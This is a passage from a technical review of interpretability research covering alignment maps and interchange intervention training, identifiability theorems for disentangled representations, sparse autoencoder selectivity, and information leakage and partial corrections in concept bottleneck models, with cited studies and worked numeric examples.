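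This resembles the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, except that here the model normally uses the direction that changes the output. The 2026 paper reports that distributed alignment search, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, finds such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore makes false matches harder to find but does not rule them out.

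Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, since a complex probe can learn a quantity that the network does not represent in any usable form. They proposed measuring how well a probe learns arbitrary labels, or how concisely it can describe the data, but never settled on a standard. Alignment maps also lack a standard for how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. Comparing the score with that of the same map on a random network at least shows how much of the score depends on training.

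Researchers can also test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, they could no longer align the random Pythia model, even with complex maps. On the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear ones did reasonably well. This is the best evidence that testing generalisation can separate real structure from fitted structure, but whether it does depends on how the new inputs differ. The random equality network scored over 80% on newly generated objects, so testing on new objects of the same kind was not strict enough there.

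Geiger, Harding and Icard put generalisation at the centre of their account. They compare the theorem to an argument that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made decades earlier, that almost any physical object implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. They accept this conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, because a researcher can use even a contrived map to work out how to control the network. But they expect a good explanation to predict what a system will do in new circumstances, including after more training. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces with the two-step algorithm should be able to do the same with arrows. A map unrelated to how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

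Their position is consistent, but it greatly weakens the claim that a network implements an algorithm. Most readers probably take that claim to mean that the network works by using the algorithm, which on this account requires further evidence.

Finally, theory could limit which maps are allowed before any are fitted. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes of representation keep a given abstraction intact. Re-expressing each variable's group of neurons separately does so, because the group still determines the variable. The map in the equality circuit mixed D₁ with D₂, so a rule against mixing groups would exclude it. But the rule can be applied only once the groups are known, and finding them is the original problem in an ordinary model.

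Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is, so they don't need to fit an algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. On the name task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, the method measures resemblance by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other, so it also relies on an assumption about linearity.

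### When the structure comes from training

Researchers fix the alignment map before interchange intervention training starts, so it cannot be adjusted to produce the right answers, and the theorem does not explain a high score. Training changes the network's weights instead, so a high score is at least a fact about the network. The score may still depend on a route that the network uses only after swaps.

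Sutter and colleagues tested what happens when someone later studies such a network with a flexible map. Their logic task had three conditions, A, B and C, each a test of whether two objects were equal. The answer was "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". They built one of these two algorithms into the second layer with interchange intervention training, then froze the network and looked for both algorithms.

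With linear maps, the trained algorithm scored perfectly in that layer. The rival scored about 75% when the network was trained to follow the first form, and about 65% when it was trained to follow the second. With non-linear maps, the gap between the two scores almost disappeared in the first case and disappeared entirely in the second. Even a network trained to follow one algorithm can therefore appear to follow another.

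The first case also suggests that the training left extra information in the layer. Take two inputs where A and C are false and B is true in only one. "A and B" and "B and C" are then false for both inputs, so a layer that held only these two values would be in the same state for both. But in the rival algorithm, setting "A or C" to true should make the answer true only for the input where B is true. No map could produce different answers from identical states, so a nearly perfect score for the rival implies that the layer still held B in some other form. Interchange intervention training does not penalise this information unless it affects the outputs after swaps. If training did remove it, different inputs would share a state, and the theorem's second condition would fail.

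The theorem becomes relevant again if researchers learn the alignment map and the weights together. Learning a rotation can be harmless if the swapped activations come directly from one linear step and go directly into another, because the network could then absorb the rotation into its weights and behave the same way. But a flexible non-linear map could learn to produce the right answers after swaps while the network changed very little. A low loss would then reflect the network and the map together, and someone who used the network without the map would have no guarantee that it had the intended structure.

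Even with a fixed alignment, a perfect score shows only that the trained algorithm fits. To argue that it fits better than other algorithms, researchers need to fit those too, using the same kind of map, as Sutter and colleagues did. Their results with linear maps support the claim that training favoured the chosen algorithm, if linear maps are the right kind to use.

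## What disentanglement theorems say interventions can identify

A flexible alignment map can fit several algorithms to one network, because matching outputs after swaps is too weak a constraint to single one out. Researchers who study disentanglement face a similar problem with data. They assume that a few hidden factors, such as an object's colour, size and position, generated each image, and they ask when a learner can recover the factors from the images. A representation is disentangled if it keeps each factor in a separate part. The answers that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. The factors are identifiable if these answers differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of the factors.

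### Why observations alone are not enough

Suppose that two independent factors, z₁ for the brightness of a shape and z₂ for its size, each follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A function g turns them into an image. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new factor also has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero, and Gaussian factors with zero covariance are independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A model that draws u₁ and u₂, rotates them back and applies g produces the same distribution of images as the original model, although neither of its factors is brightness or size. More images would therefore not help a learner choose between the two models.

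Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that a learner cannot usually recover independent sources from a non-linear mixture of them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one.

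The proof reduces other distributions to the Gaussian case by converting each factor to a Gaussian one, rotating the results, and converting them back. For example, take two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, with values (0.5, 0.9). The matching Gaussian values are (0, 1.28), the 45-degree rotation gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.818, 0.818). If only the first factor changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is (0.965, 0.5), so both new factors change. The new factors are still independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

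A method may still succeed on particular kinds of data, but the theorem means that any success depends on assumptions about the data and the method. In 2018, the leading methods compressed each image into a few numbers and penalised statistical dependence between those numbers. The penalty cannot solve the problem by itself, because the rotated factors are independent too.

Locatello and colleagues tested six such methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. Settings that did well on one data set matched or beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the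 time, even when the researchers used the same score for both.

### How interventions break the tie

Suppose the learner also has a second set of images in which z₁ is always 0, but does not know which factor is fixed. In the rotated model, u₁ and u₂ both equal z₂/√2 on these images, so both vary. A learner that requires one coordinate to stay constant on the second set can therefore reject the rotated model. More generally, a coordinate a·z₁ + b·z₂ stays constant only if b is zero, so the constant coordinate must be z₁, up to scale and offset.

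This constrains z₂ less, because the representation (z₁, z₁ + z₂) also has one constant coordinate on the second set. To rule out that representation, the learner needs data from an intervention on z₂ as well, or must assume that the factors are independent.

Pairs of images can also help the learner distinguish between the models. Suppose a pair shows the same shape before and after its brightness changes, with factors (0.3, 1.2) and then (−0.8, 1.2). In the rotated model, u₁ falls and u₂ rises, each by 0.78. If the learner knows that only one factor changes in each pair, it can reject the rotated model. It still cannot tell which factor should come first or what units to use.

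### What the main theorems require

Two theorems use pairs of images. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the factors are independent, while *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) allows them to cause one another. Other theorems, including those in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) and *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022), use separate data sets with no pairing between individual images. All four papers assume enough data to determine the distributions exactly.

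| Theorem | Data | Main assumptions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues, 2020 | Pairs in which an unknown subset of factors changes | Independent, continuous factors; a smooth, invertible generator; a known number of changes; enough variety to single out each factor | Order, and a separate re-expression of each factor |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs before and after a random, unlabelled intervention on at most one factor | Real-valued factors with no causal loops; a smooth, invertible generator; interventions on every factor that cut it off from its causes | Order, and a separate re-expression of each factor |
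| Ahuja and colleagues | Ordinary data, plus a data set for each factor in which that factor is constant | A polynomial generator that never gives two sets of factors the same image; factors that can vary in every direction | Order, scale and starting point |
| Squires and colleagues | Data from an intervention on each factor | Linear causal relations and a linear generator | Order and scale |

Interventions always leave some ambiguity in the recovered factors. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) points out that the factors' order and scale cannot be recovered in its setting because nobody observes the factors. A learner may find a coordinate that tracks brightness, but the data do not label it as brightness.

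The 2020 theorem's variety requirement is easy to break. For each factor, there must be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. If lighting and background always change together, neither can be the only unchanged factor, so the theorem does not apply. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, one with images of a real robot, and reliably obtained disentangled representations without labels when there was enough variety. They did not need to know how many factors had changed, because a simple rule could estimate this from the pairs.

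Brehmer and colleagues prove their theorem by comparing two models that produce the same pairs. Interventions on different factors produce differently shaped sets of pairs, so each intervention in one model must correspond to exactly one in the other. Each intervention also gives its factor a new value that does not depend on the previous state. The same must hold for the matching factor in the other model, which is possible only if that factor re-expresses the first factor without mixing in the others.

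In one of their experiments, a robot arm pressed buttons that switched on lights, and some lights affected others. Their method scored 0.97 out of 1 for disentanglement, while a similar method that assumed independent factors scored 0.34. It had trouble when the lights could only be on or off, and in other tests its performance declined with more than about ten factors. The trouble with on-off lights matters here because high-level models in interchange intervention training often use discrete variables, such as digits or truth values, which the theorem does not cover.

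The proof by Ahuja and colleagues has two steps. They first show that if the true and learned generators are both polynomials of the same degree, each learned factor must be a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. For example, with one factor z and generators of degree two, the learned factor ẑ and its square must both be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained z², ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ can only be linear in z.

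The second step uses the data in which one factor zᵢ is fixed. The learner makes one of its coordinates constant on these data:

ẑₖ = a · z₋ᵢ + e·zᵢ + b,

where z₋ᵢ stands for all the other factors and a for their weights. Since the other factors vary in every direction, ẑₖ can be constant only if a is zero. The coordinate therefore depends on zᵢ alone.

This argument needs a factor to be constant, but it does not matter how it is made constant. Ahuja and colleagues note that selecting images with the same background colour would also work. When the generator is not a polynomial, fixing each factor at one value is not enough, and even using many values gives only approximate recovery.

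Weaker interventions leave more undetermined. A hard intervention removes a factor's dependence on its causes, whereas a soft one may change that dependence without removing it. With some soft interventions, Ahuja and colleagues can separate groups of factors from one another but not the factors within a group. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, 2024) find that soft interventions in linear models leave a class of possible causal graphs and parameters.

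Squires and colleagues prove that if even one factor has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. Identification does not require knowing which factor each intervention targets, but knowing which interventions share a target helps. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) shows that, for interventions on single factors, that knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets, except for the factors' names.

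### Pointer digits that a swap cannot distinguish

Interchange intervention training starts with much more information than these theorems assume. The researcher chooses each variable and its location, and knows the correct output after every swap. The choice of swaps still limits what the training can establish about a variable.

In the handwritten-digit task used by Geiger and colleagues, for example, pointer digits 4, 5 and 6 all select the bottom-left image, so replacing a 4 with a 5 or a 6 in the pointer position never changes the answer. A network would pass every swap of the pointer whether its top-left quadrant stored only which image to select, stored the digit itself, or failed to distinguish 4 from 6.

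To state this precisely, let W ← v mean setting the variable W directly to the value v. Two values v and v′ are equivalent if

H(b | W ← v) = H(b | W ← v′) for every base b and every variable W into which the training copies v and v′.

With ordinary swaps, the pointer's value only ever goes into the pointer position, so the ten digits fall into the classes {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Typed interventions can also copy the value into another position, where the digit itself can be the answer. Suppose the base's pointer is 2, which selects the top-right image. Copying a pointer value of 5 into the top-right position should change the answer to 5, and copying a 6 there should change it to 6. A network that stored 5 and 6 identically could not do both, so each digit is now in its own class.

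In this network, the quadrants probably did hold different activations for 4, 5 and 6, because the aligned layer was early and still close to the image. But a perfect score on ordinary pointer swaps would not have shown that. It would support the claim that the quadrant determines which image the network selects, but not that the network can use the quadrant to tell all ten digits apart.

Typed swaps still leave some freedom in how the network represents values. It can represent a 5 with any activations that have the right effects, and it can keep extra details such as the handwriting style. It can also label values differently from the high-level model. In the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, a network could store the opposite of the high-level model's value for both pairs. Every swap would still give the right output, because two truth values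 match exactly when their opposites do. This freedom is harmless, like the freedom in the order and scale of factors in the theorems.

### Recovering a factor and imposing a variable

Disentanglement theorems concern factors that generated the data and that the learner tries to find. In interchange intervention training, the researcher chooses the variables and trains the network to contain them. If the swaps fully identify a variable, this is a fact about the training objective and does not show that an ordinary model has the variable.

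A researcher could try to apply the theorems to an ordinary model by treating its activations as the observations. The theorems might then show how to recover the factors that the activations encode, but the network may not use all of them. For example, a method with a perfect guarantee could, like a probe, recover a sum from a neuron that has no outgoing connections and so cannot affect the network's output.

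Disentanglement theorems require changes to the factors behind the data, such as the tense of a sentence, whereas interpretability researchers change activations inside a network.

### Saying what a claim covers

Some confusion about such results comes from how researchers describe them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every interpretability claim should specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about. The equivalence class is the set of explanations the evidence leaves open.

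The problem has been compared to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, what researchers can identify in a network depends on what they do to it. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method that learns from those changes may recover their combination but cannot separate them.

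For the digit network, the estimand could be the share of correct answers after a swap, and the intervention class could be all typed swaps of one quadrant on grids like those in the test. The equivalence class would then include every network that gives the same answers after these swaps, even one that computes them differently in ordinary runs. Stated this way, the claim is narrower than "the network implements the algorithm".

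Joshi and colleagues also distinguish between finding a correlation, showing the effect of an intervention, and saying what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests, finding activations that predict refusal shows a correlation. Changing those activations and measuring how often the model refuses shows the effect of an intervention. A claim about a particular case might be that a specific change would have made the model refuse a prompt it actually answered.

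In most sciences, this last kind of claim is very hard to test because nobody can repeat the same event with one thing changed. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with a given change to its activations, which makes the claim easier to check. Deciding what the change means and what else should stay fixed is harder. The open questions that Joshi and colleagues list include when swapping activations in a transformer amounts to a counterfactual of this kind.

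A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had shown. A common example was saying that a component "encodes" something after an experiment that measured only the effect of a swap. Most papers do not state an estimand, so the researchers inferred the strength of each claim from common verbs. The figure therefore measures ambiguous wording rather than false results.

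How much a researcher needs to identify depends on the intended use. Under one proposal, a simple classifier needs the right information only up to an invertible linear mixture and a shift. Steering a model's behaviour may require separating groups of related concepts, and editing one piece of knowledge requires separating individual elements.

Neel Nanda and colleagues have defended a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers judge a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is a good guide to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. This seems right, although researchers still have to run experiments to rule out the remaining explanations, not just name them.

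### Testing interpretability methods on known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested whether common interpretability methods separate concepts whose correct labels are known. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They ran the sentences through two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tried to find the four concepts in the activations.

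Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. By standard correlational measures, most of its features were sensitive to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to predict a concept as well as it could. Probes trained with labels found the concepts better than any autoencoder did, until the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences reached 0.9.

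These results suggested that changing a feature would change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. The selectivity of a feature is

selectivity = |effect on its own concept value| / Σ |effect on values of other concepts|.

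The table gives the average selectivity at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 between two concept values in the training data. Top-K autoencoders allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Shift autoencoders learn from the differences between paired sentences, and a theorem guarantees that, under suitable conditions, they can identify concepts up to order and scale.

| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
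|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine values of other concepts, so the average side effect would be a little under half the size of the intended one, which is still far from separate control.

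As their theory predicts, the shift autoencoders continued to find concepts about equally well even when two concepts were completely correlated in the training data. But their average selectivity was below that of the Top-K autoencoders in all four settings, though some individual features did much better, with a best score of 1.29 in one setting. The theoretical guarantee covers recovering concepts from activations, and it did not ensure that changing a typical feature would affect only one concept.

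Mueller and colleagues also checked whether the features interfered with one another by changing two together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects. The sum accounted for 98% to 100% of the variation, so interactions between features cannot explain the side effects. For example, if one feature raised both positive sentiment and science, and another raised only science, their effects could add up perfectly, but using the first to change sentiment would still change science too.

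The experiment was limited to four concepts in artificial sentences. Setting a feature to five times its highest value probably creates states outside the natural distribution, so milder changes might have fewer side effects. The features that best detect a concept in the input may also differ from those that control it in the output, which is why Mueller and colleagues tried a second way of choosing features. Even so, the gap between detection and control is a problem for anyone who relies on correlational scores alone.

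They suggest that future methods could train for independent control directly, perhaps using causal abstraction. Interchange intervention training already trains for effects rather than correlations, which helps if the aim is to build a controllable network. This training does not help with an ordinary model, whose weights have to stay fixed.

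## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks past the concepts

Sparse autoencoders are used to find concepts in a trained network, and changing one of the features they find often changes other concepts too. For a concept bottleneck model, researchers instead list the concepts in advance and train a network to predict them and compute its answer from the predictions. A user can read the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see the answer change.

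### How a concept score can carry the answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the paper that named the design, uses the example of arthritis. One part of the network, g, maps an X-ray x to a score for each concept, such as bone spurs. A second part, f, predicts the severity of the arthritis from those scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

In a causal model, each concept would be an intermediate variable, and correcting a concept would set its variable directly. But researchers specify only what the variables mean, and f learns from data how the answer depends on them.

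Training requires images with labels for both the concepts and the answer. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, while f learns to predict the answer from the true labels. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores instead. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the concepts. All three versions were about as accurate as a standard network. A standard network that also learned to predict the concepts as a side task was more accurate still, but its answer did not depend on the predicted concepts, so correcting them could not change the answer.

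The scores can contain more than the concepts. Suppose that severity runs from 0 to 2, with one point for bone spurs and one for a narrowed joint. Each occurs in half of the images, independently of the other, but the concept list includes only bone spurs. Joint training could then produce these scores:

| Bone spurs | Narrowed joint | Score for bone spurs | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | 0 |
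| no | yes | 0.2 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0.8 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 2 |

A score above 0.5 always correctly indicates bone spurs. The predictor f can also always get the severity right by distinguishing the four scores. The score therefore contains two bits of information, one about bone spurs and one that is leakage.

Joint training rewards this leak. With cross-entropy, the concept loss averages 0.164 for the scores in the table, compared with 0.105 if g gave 0.9 to every image with spurs and 0.1 to every image without. But f can then detect the narrowing, which reduces the loss on severity from 0.693 to almost zero. The leak therefore lowers the total loss unless the concept loss has more than about 12 times the weight of the answer loss. The network could also make the increase in concept loss smaller by using scores such as 0.99 and 0.999.

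The leak causes trouble when someone sets a concept's score by hand. Suppose that f treats any score absent from its training data like the nearest score in that data. For an image with spurs but no narrowing, the spur score is 0.8 and f correctly outputs 1. If a doctor rightly confirms the spurs by setting the score to 1, f treats it like 0.9 and changes the output to 2, which is wrong. A common alternative is to set the score of a concept that is present to the 95th percentile of its training scores. Here that is 0.9, so the output is again 2.

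Rounding the score to 0 or 1 before f receives it would stop the leak. But f would then have no information about the narrowing and could predict the severity correctly only half the time.

### Training networks to respond to corrections

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector rather than a single score. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction swaps one for the other. Both vectors can carry extra information about the image, so that information can remain after a correction.

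Training usually includes some corrections. For example, when Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained such a model for comparison in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), they set a random 25% of the concepts to their true values. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) describes an intervention-aware version, which adds a separate model that chooses the corrections and a loss on the answers after simulated corrections.

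Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that these methods all approximate one objective:

L_int = average of Loss( f(g(x | C ← c)), y ).

Here C ← c sets every listed concept to its true value, and y is the correct answer. Training adds this term to the usual losses on the concepts and the answer.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply a similar idea to networks that have no concept layer. They first train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z of one layer. To make a correction, they look for new activations z′ that are close to z but from which the probe reads the desired concepts c′:

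minimise λ · Loss( q(z′), c′ ) + distance(z, z′).

The later layers, r, then compute the answer from z′. Laguna and colleagues define a network's intervenability as the average reduction in loss that corrections produce:

intervenability = average of [ Loss( r(z), y ) − Loss( r(z′), y ) ].

To increase it, they fine-tune the network on

(1 − β) · Loss( r(z), y ) + β · Loss( r(z′), y ).

In their main experiments β is 1, so they train only the later layers, and only on corrected activations. This requires concept labels for a small data set but not for the original training data.

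In one of their tests, the network had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were labels for particular findings, such as a fracture. Correcting the concepts did not help the original network, but it helped the fine-tuned network more than it helped a concept bottleneck model. The table shows how well the networks performed without corrections. Each figure is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, or an average of such probabilities when there are several classes. Guessing would score 0.5.

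| Data | Original network | Concept bottleneck | Fine-tuned to predict concepts | Fine-tuned on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| Animal photographs | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.879 | not tested | 0.870 | 0.873 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.808 |

### Whether the concepts drive unedited predictions

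The X-ray result shows that training on corrected activations can also change what a network does in ordinary runs. The extra data alone probably does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the same data to predict the concepts did not improve the score.

But the gain does not show that the network now bases its unedited predictions on the concepts. Laguna and colleagues found that the fine-tuning also made networks less overconfident, so it may act partly as a general regulariser. Corrections are also easy to use in the X-ray task, because the network predicts whether there are any findings, and a list of the true findings almost determines the answer.

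A network could even respond correctly to every correction without using the concepts the rest of the time. If g produces its scores with a sigmoid function, they lie strictly between 0 and 1, while a corrected score is exactly 0 or 1. The predictor could learn to rely on a score only when it is exactly 0 or 1, and otherwise use leaked information. Setting corrected scores to percentiles of the uncorrected scores makes this harder, because the same values also occur without a correction.

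In an experiment reported by Espinosa Zarlenga, a standard network was trained to classify birds, with no loss for predicting concepts. During training, 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer were sometimes set to the true values of 22 concepts. The network learned to respond to these corrections. The neurons also learned to predict their concepts when left uncorrected, with an average score of 0.81 on the measure used in the table above, compared with about 0.94 for models trained on concept labels.

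The proposed explanation is that training favours simple solutions. If f has to use a neuron for a concept whenever someone sets that neuron, the simplest solution is for g to encode the same concept there in ordinary runs. This is good evidence that training on corrections affects the unedited representation. It is weaker evidence that f relies on the neuron in ordinary runs, because a neuron can encode a concept while the answer depends mainly on other neurons.

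A more direct test would be an interchange intervention on the concept scores, then another on everything else. If exchanging the scores hardly changed the answers, the answers could not depend much on the concepts. Because the exchanged scores come from ordinary runs, f could not treat a correction differently because of its value alone.

### A real bottleneck and what it costs

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows directly from the usual objective. The concept loss requires each part of the representation to contain its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, a part could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

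To fix this, they penalize anything in a part z_j that its concept c_j does not determine. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows with the squared distance between z_j and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. They also add random noise to z_j, which makes small differences hard to read. In the arthritis example, the penalty would push the scores for images with spurs towards one value, whether or not the joint was narrowed.

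To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose facts about each image that were not on the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these facts the representation removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The table gives this share and the task accuracy, both in percent, for an ordinary concept bottleneck and for one with the strongest penalty.

| Data | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
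|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Simple 3D shapes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the first two tasks, the listed concepts contain little information about the answer, so the ordinary models must have obtained it almost entirely through leakage. On the robot task, leakage was 43.2% for concept embedding models, higher than the 35.0% for a standard network without concepts. The ordinary bottlenecks on these two tasks also kept information irrelevant to the answer.

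The penalty works less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it removed only about 5% of the measured leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult for varied data.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. With the weakest penalty on the 3D shapes, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy to about 30%, which suggests that the network could reach only about that accuracy from the concepts alone. Under the weakest penalty, the representation must therefore still have contained the answer, even though it had lost nearly all the information about the facts that the measure covered.

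Almudévar and colleagues argue that a loss of accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that predictions rely less on unlisted information. In the ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes made predictions worse. With the penalty, corrections helped more, especially on the two photo datasets with the most room for improvement, CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs.

### The defence of leakage

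Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but objects to trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list cannot reach the accuracy users expect. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes allowing "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the rest of the representation to contain whatever the image reveals about the answer that the concepts miss. Localisation requires the information a concept provides about the answer to be in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

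In the arthritis example, the network could represent bone spurs in one neuron and narrowing in another, unlabelled one. Confirming the spurs would then leave the information about narrowing intact, and the predicted severity would still be correct. Under some assumptions, minimising L_int is provably equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Localisation has no such proof and is supposed to result from the preference for simple solutions.

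The main evidence comes from a data set of 200 bird species, with the concept list cut from 112 to 22. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained bottleneck with a hybrid model that had 500 unlabelled neurons beside the 22 concepts and used a strong L_int term. The hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the bottleneck, and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also responded well to corrections, but hybrids trained without L_int did not.

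The two models seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs to f with the largest weights. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, while two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01. So a leaky model need not be less interpretable by the usual measures, and critics should say which measure they mean.

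This is a fair challenge to the claim that leakage always makes corrections unreliable, but it is less convincing as a defence of the explanations. A reader can learn little from the five largest weights about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the hybrid's extra accuracy must come largely from outside the concept list. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage would explain no more while making more mistakes. But when a model can use only its concepts, someone who reads them knows everything that f used. With the hybrid, the reader would also need an estimate of how much the concepts contributed.

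### Corrections that make the answer worse on the way

L_int covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but a doctor would probably correct only one or two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*.

The arthritis example shows the problem if the list now includes both spurs and narrowing, and f adds the two scores. Suppose an image shows spurs but no narrowing, and the network mistakes the spurs for narrowing. The scores are (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), but the sum is still 1, so the answer is correct. Correcting only the spurs score gives (1, 1) and an answer of 2. Correcting the narrowing score as well gives the right answer again. L_int is zero for this image, yet the first correction makes the answer wrong, whichever score the doctor corrects first.

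Verghese and colleagues prove that models can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage, yet corrections can still do them arbitrarily large harm. The conditions concern what the representation contains, but f may respond badly when a corrected concept is combined with unchanged leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of this study, had already pointed out in the earlier defence of leakage that properties of the representation alone cannot guarantee a good response.

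Their proposed remedy penalises each additional correction that increases the loss:

L_mono = average of max( 0, loss after one more correction − loss before it ).

During training, corrections are sampled at every stage. The penalty adjusts f and the unlabelled part of the representation, but not the concept predictions.

They tested it on the birds, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. When training included no loss on corrections, correcting all the concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them all decreased the average loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some stage. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4% and the average largest increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. Corrections did harm more often when the concept list left more of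 the answer unexplained.

The share of harmful orders overstates the problem because it counts any increase, however small. L_mono might also make corrections safer by making the answer depend less on the concepts. In the example, the scores (1, 1) imply a severity of 2. To answer 1 for that image without making mistakes on images that show both features, f would have to override the concepts with leaked information.

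Marcou and colleagues let a correction change the unlabelled part as well. They model the concept scores z_c and the unlabelled values z_r with one joint Gaussian distribution. After a correction, the expected unlabelled values become

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ ( z_c − μ_c ),

where μ_r and μ_c are the original predictions, and the matrices Σ describe how the values vary together. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, for example, raising the concept's score by 3 raises the unlabelled value by 1.5. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on incomplete lists, with corrections that still work.

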